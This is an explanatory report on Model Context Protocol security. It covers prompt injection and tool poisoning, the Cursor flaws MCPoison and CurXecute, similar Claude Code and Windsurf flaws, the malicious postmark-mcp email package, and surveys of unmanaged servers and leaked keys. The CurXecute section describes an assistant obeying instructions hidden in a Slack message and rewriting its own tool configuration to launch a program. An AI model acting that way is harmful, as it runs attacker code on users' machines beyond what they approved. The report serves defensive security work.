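# Security of Model Context Protocol servers: user-configured connections, unmanaged endpoints and gateways

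## How an AI assistant reaches tools through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI assistant to query a database or update an issue tracker had to write a connector for that specific assistant and service. With MCP, the owner of the issue tracker writes one program, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025.

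The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads in July across their main software development kits, the code libraries developers use to build MCP programs. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, above 400 million a month, after a fourfold rise during the year. Download counts measure use only loosely, because an automated build that fetches the library twenty times a day adds twenty to the count. They also don't show how many MCP programs run inside a given company.

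A company's security team often can't find out how many tools are connected to its employees' AI applications. In many of these applications, a user can connect a new tool by adding a few lines to a text file, without anyone else's approval.

### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant), Cursor, or the editor VS Code with GitHub Copilot. A server is a program that offers tools to hosts, such as tools for searching an issue tracker or controlling a web browser. The client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to exactly one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes VS Code creating one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it connects to a server for local files.

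An MCP server can be a small program on the user's own laptop, although the word "server" leads some newcomers to expect a machine in a data centre.

The language model does not connect to tools or servers directly. It exchanges text with the host, which acts on the model's output, so most of the responsibility falls on the host. Under *Architecture* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, the host controls which connections exist, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

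That isolation separates the servers from each other, but the host gathers the tools of every connected server into a single collection for the model, and the results from all of them enter the same conversation. This matters for security because an assistant connected to a public forum and a private code store can read from one and write to the other within a single task.

### One request from start to finish

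For example, a developer who has fixed a login bug might ask a coding assistant to close ticket WEB-214. The host is already connected to a server for the company's issue tracker.

Before the model can use the tracker, the host needs to know what the tracker's server offers. The client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a tool definition for each tool: the name, description and input format that the model will read. Here is an invented one, in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification:

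```json
{
  "name": "close_ticket",
  "description": "Close a ticket once the work on it is finished.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string", "description": "Ticket number" },
      "comment": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` specifies which values the model should supply, here a required ticket number and an optional comment. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output format, and annotations, which are the server's description of the tool's behavior. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

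The Model Context Protocol project's specification of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions relied on. A client can therefore request the list of tools immediately, and every request carries its own protocol version and client details.

Next the host sends the model the developer's message and a list of the tools it may use. Some hosts include every tool's full definition at once. Claude Code by default starts with the tool names and lets the model search for full definitions when it needs them, which saves room in the model's input. Once the model has the description of `close_ticket`, it matches the developer's message to that description and produces a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments.

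At this point the host can stop and ask the developer for permission. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them. Because the specification uses "should" rather than "must" for both, a host that doesn't ask for permission still conforms to the standard.

If the developer agrees, or the host doesn't ask, the client sends the call. Without the technical envelope around it, the message looks like this:

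```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_ticket",
    "arguments": {
      "id": "WEB-214",
      "comment": "Fixed in the login patch."
    }
  }
}
```

The server then contacts the issue tracker with a credential it holds, such as an API key (a password for programs) or an access token (a string that proves to a service that its holder may act for a user). The tracker closes the ticket and records the change under the credential's account. This record does not necessarily show that a model chose the action.

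The server then returns a result, such as the text "Ticket WEB-214 closed." The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes its answer to the developer. If the call fails, perhaps because the ticket doesn't exist, the server marks the result as an error and describes the problem. The host should pass that description to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A server can also reply that it needs more information from the user, such as a missing user name. The client then collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer included.

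A server can add tools or reword the descriptions of existing ones after the user has approved the connection. The host detects the change when it next requests the tool list, or sooner if it has subscribed to change notifications. A review of a server's tools therefore covers only what the server offered at the time.

### Prompt injection

In this exchange, text from the server reaches the model twice, first as the tool definition and then as the result. The model receives both in the same stream of text as the developer's request, which allows an attack with no close equivalent in older software.

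In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The text can be a document, an email, a web page or the output of a tool.

Suppose a stranger can file tickets in a developer's issue tracker, and writes one that asks the assistant to copy a private file into a public comment. When the developer later asks the assistant to summarise the open tickets, the MCP server delivers the malicious ticket to the assistant, even though the server is working exactly as its maker intended. Anthropic warns Claude Code users in particular about servers that fetch outside content. When the hidden instructions are in a tool definition instead, the attack is called tool poisoning, and the attacker either controls the server or has tampered with it.

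Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) surveyed attacks on the protocol in *Systematization of Knowledge* and found that researchers treat the host's request for human approval as the main, and often the only, defence against harmful actions by agents. They described the protocol before its July 2026 revision, but the revision kept approval as a recommendation to the makers of hosts.

### What a configuration entry sets in motion

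A host reads the list of servers to use from a configuration file. Claude Code reads a project's shared entries from `.mcp.json` in the project's top folder. The example below has the same structure as the one in Anthropic's *Connect to MCP servers*. The remote server here is an invented issue tracker, and the local one is Playwright, a real package that lets a model operate a web browser.

```json
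{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp.example.com/tickets"
    },
    "browser": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@playwright/mcp@latest"]
    }
  }
}
```

| Line | What it makes the host do |
| --- | --- |
| `"mcpServers"` | Treat everything inside as a list of servers to connect |
| `"tickets"` | Label this server's tools "tickets"; the writer of the file makes the label up |
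| `"type": "http"` | Reach the server over the network |
| `"url"` | Send every message for this server to this address |
| `"browser"` | Label the second server's tools "browser" |
| `"type": "stdio"` | Start a program on this machine and talk to it directly |
| `"command": "npx"` | Run `npx`, a tool that downloads JavaScript packages and executes them |
| `"args"` | Tell `npx` to install without asking (`-y`), which package to run, and to take its newest version (`@latest`) |

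Claude Code starts the `browser` entry's command as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has (hence "stdio"). This is a local server, and it runs with the user's permissions. It can read the developer's files, including saved passwords and the SSH keys that give access to other machines, even if its tools don't need them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a start command that launches a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key to an outside address. Such a command fits in the `command` and `args` lines of an ordinary-looking entry. Because the `browser` entry specifies `@latest`, the code that runs next month may differ from the code the developer tried.

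The project recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files and the network. It requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full and get their approval before running it.

For the `tickets` entry, the client opens a network connection and starts nothing on the laptop. It sends each message as an HTTP POST, the ordinary web request for submitting data. The operator of this remote server can't read the developer's disk through the connection. The operator does receive the arguments of every call, plus whatever access to the tracker the developer has granted. Developers often grant that access through a browser sign-in using OAuth, a web standard that lets a program act on a user's account elsewhere without receiving the password. The operator can also send back any text, so prompt injection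 works as well over the network as it does from a local program.

The transport pages of the specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), state that local and remote servers use the same messages with the same meaning. A tool on the user's laptop therefore looks the same to the model as one on a remote server.

Configuration entries often hold secrets. An `env` field passes settings such as an API key to a local program, and a `headers` field attaches a token to each request sent to a remote server. Claude Code accepts a reference to an environment variable in place of the secret itself, but doesn't require one. A developer who pastes an API key into `.mcp.json` and commits the file shares the key with everyone who can read the repository.

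### Who can write an entry, and who notices

Claude Code reads server entries from several files, and different people control them.

| Where the entry sits | Who can write it | Whom it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `~/.claude.json`, in the user's home folder | The user, by command or by hand | That user, in one project or in all of them |
| `.mcp.json`, in the project's top folder | Anyone who can change the repository | Everyone who copies the project and approves the server |
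| `managed-mcp.json`, in a system folder | An administrator of the machine | Every user of the machine, whose own servers then no longer load |

Some servers load without any edit to these files. Plugins, which are add-on packages for Claude Code, can include their own servers. When a person signs in to Claude Code, it automatically loads the connectors they have added to their Claude account on the web, so a server added at home can become available on a work laptop. Other hosts have their own configuration files, such as `claude_desktop_config.json` for Anthropic's chat application, Claude Desktop, and an entry in one host's file has no effect on other hosts. A complete inventory would have to cover every host, user and project folder on each machine.

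An organisation that has set nothing up sees very little of how its staff use MCP servers. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, anyone running Claude Code can connect any server by default. Anthropic checks the servers in its own public directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security. Claude Code can report which servers and tools people use, but only after an administrator has configured an export of usage data and turned on a separate setting that includes server and tool names. Until then, a network log may show connections to a remote server's address. For a local server, it may show a package download and any traffic the program itself sends out, which is hard to tell from ordinary work on a developer's machine. The messages between the host and a local server never cross the network.

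An unmanaged server is one that people use but that the organisation has neither listed nor approved. The trade press usually calls this "shadow MCP". McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, wrote that at most of the platform teams his company had talked to over the past year, developers had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for shared infrastructure could ask about them. McLuckie is the chief executive of a software vendor in this market, and his claim is an impression from these conversations rather than a count. It is still plausible, because by default adding a server takes one command, which is quicker than asking permission.

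### Three places for central control

An organisation can apply its rules to MCP connections on the user's device, in the company login system, or on the network between hosts and servers.

On the device, an administrator installs settings that the host reads at startup and the user can't change. These settings can include an allowlist of servers, and the host blocks any server not on it. Because the host both starts local programs and opens network connections, the settings can block either. They apply only to the host that reads them, so a restriction written for Claude Code doesn't affect a second AI application on the same laptop.

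The login system, or identity provider, is a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra that confirms who a user is. If a remote server accepts only access tokens that depend on the company login, the organisation can grant and withdraw access to that server centrally. Enterprise Managed Authorization, an optional addition to the protocol for this purpose, is an official extension in the July 2026 release. The login system cannot control access to a server that does not require a login, and a local program that reads files from the disk does not need one.

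An organisation can place a gateway between hosts and many servers, which are called the gateway's upstream servers. The gateway is a service that offers these servers at one address and applies common rules. It can read the tool name and arguments in each call, so it can record calls, refuse some of them, and check arguments against the tool's input format before anything reaches a production system, as McLuckie recommends. The July release made routing easier by putting the tool's name in a header of each HTTP request. But a gateway handles only the traffic sent to it. Developers who can still edit their own configuration files can bypass it by entering an upstream server's direct address or adding a `stdio` entry.

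## Cursor's configuration files and the programs they started

Cursor is a code editor built around an AI assistant. Like Claude Code, it reads MCP server entries from configuration files and starts the programs named in the `stdio` entries. In the summer of 2025, researchers at two security companies found separate ways to make Cursor start a program the user had never agreed to run. In one attack, a colleague changed the command after the user had approved it. In the other, instructions hidden in a stranger's chat message led Cursor's assistant to write the entry.

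### MCPoison: approval of a name

Each time a user opens a project, Cursor looks for a folder named `.cursor` and processes any MCP entries inside it. The first time it finds an entry, it prompts the user for approval. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point tested what happened when an entry changed after approval. They called the flaw MCPoison.

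Take this invented entry, which starts a small program for tidying code:

```json
"formatter": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["tools/format.js"]
}
```

Cursor tied the user's approval to the label `formatter` and never checked whether `command` and `args` had changed since. An attacker could therefore commit a harmless entry to a shared repository, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change its `command` or `args`. The next time the colleague fetched the changes or reopened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking. Charikov and colleagues used this to run a program that gave them remote control of the victim's machine and restarted whenever the victim opened the project.

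According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws (CVE), the attacker must already be able to write to a branch that the victim uses, or to files on the victim's machine. Someone with that access could also hide code in a test or a build script, but a colleague would have to run it. Cursor ran the changed command as soon as colleagues opened the project, and the earlier prompt had given them reason to think that they decided what ran.

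At each start, Cursor did not check whether the entry in the file still matched the one the user had approved. Version 1.3 added this check. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any edit to an entry, even one extra space, now makes the approval prompt appear again.

That repair covers only the text of the entry. If the entry starts `tools/format.js`, an attacker who can write to the repository can edit that script without changing the entry. Similarly, an entry that specifies `@latest` stays the same when the package it runs changes. The stricter check also prompts users after every harmless edit, and some will stop reading the prompts.

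### How one edit reaches every colleague

Teams keep MCP entries in the repository so that a new member who copies the project gets the same tools as everyone else, without any setup.

Each developer works on a full copy of the repository and regularly fetches other people's changes. The configuration file arrives with the code as ordinary text, but the editor executes its `command` line. If thirty people had approved `formatter`, a single commit under the old rules would have started the attacker's program on thirty laptops as each person next opened the project, running with that person's permissions. The attacker needs access only to the repository, and one stolen developer account is enough for that.

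Code review is an effective safeguard where the team enforces it. SentinelOne, a security vendor, advises teams to limit who can write to repositories that contain MCP entries and to set branch protection rules. These rules usually cover the main branch, but developers also open each other's unfinished branches, often before anyone has reviewed them.

### CurXecute: an entry written by the assistant

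The second flaw required no access to the repository. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that Abu and others at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, named CurXecute. The attack began with a user who had connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack through an MCP server.

1. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, with instructions for the assistant in it.
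2. The user asks Cursor to summarise their Slack messages.
3. The assistant reads the attacker's message along with the others and follows the instructions, which tell it to "improve" the user's MCP configuration.
4. Cursor saves the new entry and starts the program it names.

The last step worked because Cursor started any new entry in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, the user's personal configuration file, without asking for confirmation. It also saved the assistant's suggested edits to disk before the user accepted them, so the program had already run by the time the user saw the suggestion and could reject it. Abu points out that the attacker could equally have used a customer support inbox or a search engine instead of Slack.

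GCVE (2025), a public database that republishes the CVE record, describes a somewhat different mechanism, in which Cursor asked for approval before the assistant edited an existing dotfile (a file whose name, or whose folder's name, begins with a dot) but not before it created a new one. By this account, the attack worked in projects that did not yet have a `.cursor/mcp.json` file, so a team that had never used MCP in a project was more exposed there than one that had. The two accounts give the same outcome but different files and different fixed versions.

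| | MCPoison | CurXecute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE number | CVE-2025-54136 | CVE-2025-54135 |
| Finders told Cursor | 16 July 2025 | 7 July 2025 |
| Finders published | 5 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Repaired version | 1.3, released on 29 July 2025 | 1.3 according to Abu; 1.3.9 according to GCVE |
| Severity score out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

Administrators looking for old installations should use version 1.3.9 as the threshold. The severity scores come from GitHub, which issued both CVE numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database scored CurXecute higher, at 9.8, because its analysts judged the attack easy and thought the attacker needed no prior access. That seems closer to Abu's account, in which the attacker only had to post one message in a public channel.

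In CurXecute, the assistant could change the list of programs that Cursor starts without the user's approval. According to the security firm Cantina, the fix in Cursor's advisory stops the assistant from writing MCP files without approval. The fix does not prevent prompt injection. A Slack message can still cause the assistant to propose a new server, and the user now has to notice that the proposal is harmful.

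Tenable, another security vendor, reports that nobody exploited either flaw before its disclosure, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of exploitation as of early August 2025.

### The same weakness in Claude Code and Windsurf

Check Point's later study of Claude Code, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), showed that a malicious repository could run shell commands on the machine of a user who copied and opened it, and could steal the user's Anthropic API key. The attack used the MCP entries, environment variables and hooks in the project's configuration. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work.

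ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, separates the findings into three flaws. The first let a project's settings file bypass the consent prompt. The second, CVE-2025-59536, let a malicious MCP configuration start commands automatically. The third, CVE-2026-21852, leaked the API key. The attacker only needed someone to open an untrusted project, whereas MCPoison required the victim to approve a harmless entry first.

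Donenfeld and Vanunu worked with Anthropic's security team after reporting the flaws. HackerNoon (2026) gives 2.0.65 as the first version that fixed the key leak. Earlier versions could send the key out before the user confirmed that they trusted the project.

Windsurf, another AI code editor, had a flaw (CVE-2026-30615) very similar to CurXecute. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes how instructions in a web page that Windsurf processes could lead the assistant to add a local server to the MCP configuration, and how Windsurf then started that server with no further action by the user. OX Security, which sells security tools for software development, lists every version as affected and no fixed version.

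OX Security found that an attacker could also steer Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot into changing their MCP configuration, but only after at least one user action. Their makers did not accept the finding as a vulnerability. Cursor replied that the user must click to accept the edit, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes several of the replies. Google replied that it knew of the issue in Gemini CLI and planned no fix in the near term.

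OX Security objects that users may click without knowing what the edit contains. The Model Context Protocol project's rule on one-click installation arguably doesn't cover an assistant's edit to a configuration file, although the edit has the same effect as a one-click installation.

### The dispute over the protocol's design

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributed the problem in all of these editors to the official MCP development kits. The kits contain a function that takes a command and its arguments and runs them as a program without checking whether the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the connection fails and the developer gets an error message, but the command has already run. OX Security considers this a design flaw in MCP that every product built on the kits inherits.

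A client can't easily check that a program is an MCP server before starting it, because the program has to be running to answer the client. Checking beforehand would require some outside statement of what the program is, such as a signed description.

OX Security's best evidence comes from web services, not code editors. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. One was Letta AI, a service for building AI agents. Its web page let users add only remote servers, but its backend still accepted the `stdio` type, so the researchers altered a request in transit and ran a command on the company's production systems. They also found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, open to the internet, where an attacker could run commands without logging in. They reported a similar flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway, that logged-in users could exploit.

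The headline figures are much weaker evidence. OX Security reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. The download count includes every program that uses the kits to start one fixed command, which no outsider can influence. The 200,000 is an estimate, and according to flyingpenguin, OX Security confirmed 7,374 publicly reachable servers as vulnerable.

OX Security raised the matter with Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, which quotes OX Security's report, Anthropic replied that starting a program is an explicit part of how `stdio` servers work, and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports a second statement to OX Security, in which Anthropic rejected the finding because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file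 change". This second reply makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before it edits a file, but not for Letta AI, where the machine's operator was never asked.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy supports Anthropic's position in more detail. A local server can run code on the machine simply because the client has started it, and the development kit does not protect either program from the other. The policy warns that the `stdio` transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions is responsible for enforcing those restrictions. According to ITPro, Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with `stdio` adapters but still holds developers responsible for securing their own code.

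OX Security had suggested two changes to the kits. Developers could define a list of permitted commands in advance for users to choose from. Or the kits could refuse free-form commands unless the developer set a flag marking the program as running in a dangerous mode.

The list would be burdensome for code editors, whose users often install new servers and write their own. It would also need careful design to be effective. Flowise, another tool for building AI agents, already permitted only certain commands, but OX Security bypassed that filter in one step because `npx`, one of the permitted commands, accepts arguments that make it run any other command. Allowlists on users' machines face the same problem when they match commands. A list that excluded `npx` and `python` would block a large share of the local servers people use today, including the Playwright entry shown earlier.

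Each developer who needs free-form commands would have to add only one line to set the flag, but existing products would break until their makers did so. The flag would have made no difference to MCPoison or CurXecute, because Cursor deliberately starts commands that its users choose and would have set it. It might well have helped a service such as Letta AI, whose developers apparently never meant to offer local servers on their own machines. The request that OX Security altered would have been refused.

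Anthropic's remedy requires almost no work from the maintainers of the kits. Instead, the makers of each host and each web service have to check every input, show the user the real command and restrict what the started program can reach. OX Security counts more than 30 separate disclosures in its research, which suggests that many of these makers will get it wrong. Anthropic has the stronger argument about editors, because some part of the software must start the program and the two Cursor flaws were faults in how Cursor asked for permission. For web services, a warning in the kit seems worth the small inconvenience.

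### What a security team could have seen

Before August 2025, a team monitoring its developers' laptops could check two things, changes to MCP configuration files and unexpected programs that AI applications start. Cantina recommends monitoring for both.

MCPoison was easier to trace than CurXecute because the repository's history held the harmless entry, the altered one, and the account and date behind each change. SentinelOne advises teams to search that history for tampering. CurXecute, as Abu describes it, changed a file in the user's home folder, which normally has no such history. A tool that records file changes would have shown Cursor writing to the file. But Cursor also writes there when a user adds a server through its settings, so the team could not have told from the record whether the user or the assistant had made the change.

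In a log of running programs, both attacks would have appeared as a new program started by Cursor. Legitimate local servers appear the same way, and coding assistants routinely run shell commands, so only a team that already had a list of expected commands could have picked out the wrong one. In CurXecute, the user might have noticed that a request to summarize messages led to a proposal to edit a configuration file, but nothing appeared on the screen with MCPoison.

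Network monitoring could have caught only what the program did after it started, because the altered entry arrived in an ordinary fetch from the repository and the malicious Slack message came over an encrypted connection along with harmless ones. Check Point's demonstration opened a connection from the laptop to the attacker's machine, which a firewall with strict rules for outgoing traffic might have blocked or at least logged. A program that only changed files on the laptop would have left no sign on the network.

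## postmark-mcp, a malicious server installed by individual users

In September 2025, the publisher of postmark-mcp changed its code after people had installed it so their AI assistants could send email. These users had chosen the program themselves, whereas in both attacks on Cursor the attacker changed which program the editor started.

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email from their software, such as invoices and password resets. It offers an MCP server as source code on GitHub but had never published it on npm, the public registry from which `npx` downloads JavaScript packages, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with the account name phanpak uploaded a working copy of Postmark's code under that name on 15 September. On 17 September, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied outgoing email to an outside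 address.

Koi, a security company that monitors software packages, found the line and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

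postmark-mcp had fifteen harmless versions before it became malicious, all released within two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and the last version, 1.0.18, to 17 September. Koi and Postmark both describe the developer as earning trust over the harmless versions, and Koi warns that such a tool can be harmless for months before becoming malicious. Here, users had no track record to judge the package by and probably relied on its name. The developer's account looked respectable, with a real person's name, a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects and 31 other npm packages.

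This kind of name confusion is easy to create. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives Slack as an example. Slack had no official MCP server at the time, but the Python package registry offered `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, neither of them from Slack.

Koi estimated the number of victims from downloads. It gives about 1,500 a week, which is close to The Hacker News's total of 1,643 because the package existed for about ten days. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi calls this a "guestimate". It counted every active download as a separate organisation, although mirrors and security scanners also download new packages automatically, and this one went through more than a dozen versions in two days. Koi named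 no victim, and it sells a gateway that blocks such packages. The true number of organisations could be far below 300.

### What the added line did

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18. When the program starts, it reads a Postmark token from an environment variable and exits if there is none. It then offers four tools that send an email, send an email from a template, list templates and read delivery statistics.

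The tool for ordinary email, `sendEmail`, builds a message from the recipient, subject and text that the model supplies. The malicious version adds a line that sets the message's `Bcc` field to a fixed address, on a domain that Koi thought was another of the developer's projects. The program passes the message to Postmark, which delivers it to both addresses. The template tool lacks the added line, so emails sent from templates were not copied.

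The assistant receives a reply with a success message, a message number, the recipient and the subject. The reply omits the blind copy.

An approval prompt would not have revealed the blind copy, because the host can show the user only the arguments that the model supplies, and the blind copy was not one of them. Even a user who checked every email before it went out would have seen the right recipient and text. The tool definitions also contained nothing unusual. Snyk recommends its own scanner, which looks for poisoned tool definitions, although it acknowledges that this attack was an ordinary backdoor in the code.

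### How the server stayed out of sight

A user could have connected the package with an entry like this one, reconstructed from the settings that the program requires:

```json
"email": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "postmark-mcp@latest"],
  "env": {
    "POSTMARK_SERVER_TOKEN": "the company's key",
    "DEFAULT_SENDER_EMAIL": "billing@example.com",
    "DEFAULT_MESSAGE_STREAM": "outbound"
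  }
}
```

This entry runs the newest version, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes as common practice. A developer who added the entry on 16 September would have received harmless code that day and the malicious version at the first restart after its release. Cursor would not have prompted the developer, because its check after MCPoison compares only the text of the entry, which would not have changed.

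Pinning a version, such as `postmark-mcp@1.0.12`, would have kept existing users on the harmless code, but would not have protected anyone who first installed the package after 17 September. Some teams refuse any package version until it has been public for a set time. A seven-day wait would have ended on 24 September, one day before Koi's report.

Like any local server, postmark-mcp could have read the user's files, but the attack did not require it. Even a sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let the copies through, because the server was designed to send email through Postmark.

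The network traffic looked ordinary because the laptop made an encrypted connection to Postmark with the company's valid token, as a genuine server would have done. Postmark's machines then delivered the extra copy, so the laptop never contacted the attacker's domain. Snyk advises companies to block outgoing traffic to that domain. This is a sensible precaution in case the developer's code did something else, but it would not have stopped the copies that Postmark delivered.

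The token sat in a local file, where the user had pasted it. To Postmark, whoever held it was the company.

The package was free, so there was no invoice or contract to trigger a review of the supplier. `npx` keeps downloaded packages in a cache folder that many software inventories don't cover. Koi says that servers like this one don't appear in a company's asset inventory.

### What the usual records would have held

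| Source of evidence | What it would have shown | What it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device monitoring | The AI application starting `npx` with `postmark-mcp` in the command | The change of 17 September, because the command stayed the same |
| Network logs | Connections to npm and to Postmark | The extra recipient, inside an encrypted request, and the delivery of the copy |
| Postmark's log of sent email | The same unfamiliar address on every message from `sendEmail` | Which person, laptop or assistant had used the token |

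The mail log is by far the best of these, and Postmark, Koi and Snyk all advise users to search it. But before 25 September, someone would have needed a reason to look. A company's Postmark administrator may not have known that an assistant had the token. If the billing software used the same token, the assistant's messages would have been a small share of the log. An alert for any outside address copied on messages to many different customers would have caught the theft within a few emails.

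Device monitoring could have found the affected laptops afterwards if it had recorded the full command that started each program. Identifying the version each laptop had run would have been harder. In the code that Snyk published, the package's description file gives the version as 1.0.14, and the server reports version 1.0.0 to the host. Anyone relying on either number would have concluded that the laptop had a harmless version. A fingerprint (hash) of the package's files would have identified the version correctly.

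### Counting the servers nobody approved

The most useful counts come from security companies that collect data from other people's machines. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) covers only developers. Pluto Security used data from its customers' devices, and Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Report* (2026) summarises activity the company observed in enterprise environments.

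| | Snyk | Pluto Security | Nightfall AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | June 2026 | Summer 2026 | August 2026 |
| Sample | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | Customers' devices, number not given | 88.9 million MCP events over three months |
| How common | 50.8% of developers had at least one server | The median organisation had 288 different servers and the median device three | 608 different packages, nearly 200 of them in one organisation |
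| Warning signs | 1 in 12 developers with servers had a high or critical security finding | Different servers grew by 72% to 98% from May to August, at four customers | Two in three packages had no verified publisher |
| What the company sells | Scanning and policy tools for developers | Discovery and control of AI tools | Monitoring of data leaving a company |

All three companies profit when a security team concludes that it can't see enough. The data still have an advantage over impressions such as McLuckie's, because software collected them from real machines. The samples are less convincing, because companies that buy tools for finding AI servers may already have more of these servers than most, and Pluto's growth figures come from only four customers.

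Installed servers are also not necessarily unmanaged. Counting unmanaged servers requires comparing a scan with each organisation's list of approved servers. Snyk, Pluto and Nightfall published no such comparison, although Pluto reports that every environment it examined had more servers than the inventory showed.

SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that 80% of the AI tools in the security company Reco's customer data had no oversight from the IT department, while organisations had authorised 79% of their ordinary online applications. The 80% also covers browser extensions and other AI tools, so it isn't a figure for MCP servers alone.

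Clutch Security, another vendor, reports figures for a whole workforce. According to nhi-mgmt-group's summary in *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, 15.28% of employees run MCP servers, about two each, and 38% of the servers are unofficial. Clutch extrapolated these rates to a hypothetical company of 10,000 people, which would have 3,056 servers, 1,161 of them unofficial. The 15% figure is unsurprisingly lower than Snyk's 50.8%, because Snyk looked only at developers. Unofficial servers are not necessarily unapproved, since a security team may have reviewed and accepted them.

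Nightfall's release is headlined "Half of Enterprise MCP Traffic Goes Unseen", based on its finding that nearly half of the organisations ran local servers, which network controls can't observe. That figure doesn't measure how much traffic went through those servers.

Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, surveyed managers for its *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026). About half of the respondents from software companies ranked MCP among their top five technology initiatives. The survey records what managers intend, and a manager who has made MCP a priority may still not know which MCP servers are on developers' laptops.

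On this evidence, a company should expect about half of its programmers to have at least one MCP server. People outside the company cannot know how many of those servers it would have refused.

### Keys in configuration files

Developers store many other keys the same way as the Postmark token in the reconstructed entry. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked passwords and keys, searches public code on GitHub. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it reported 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025. When it tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. The most common kinds gave access to search services, databases, and developer tools such as Figma and Notion.

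Secrets in MCP files make up fewer than one in a thousand of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. The count excludes keys in private repositories and in files that never left the laptop. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The 8.8% is also a minimum, because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of key.

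GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides. Some show the key inside the MCP entry as a command-line argument, and examples for the Postgres database include a full connection address with the user name and password. Security monitoring software that records the command used to start each new program will also copy any key in that command into its logs.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports on the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, which Skverer's employer, Astrix, classified with a language model. By that classification, 88% of the servers needed a credential, and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which typically work until someone revokes them. Only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that took an API key, 79% read it from an environment variable.

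Astrix's headline figure is 5,200 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not hold a real server, which leaves some 3,600 or 3,700. The sample leans towards popular projects because GitHub's search returned the most highly rated first. The classifier read the instructions but not the code, and it could not identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers. Skverer himself doubts the 88%. The gap between 53% and 8.5% is large enough that even a good deal of error would not close it.

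The 79% sounds worse than it is, because an environment variable is only the way a program receives its key, and the risk depends on where the key was before that. Alongside the study, Astrix published a free tool that fetches the key from a secure store and passes it to the server in an environment variable. Astrix also sells a product that issues short-lived credentials to AI agents.

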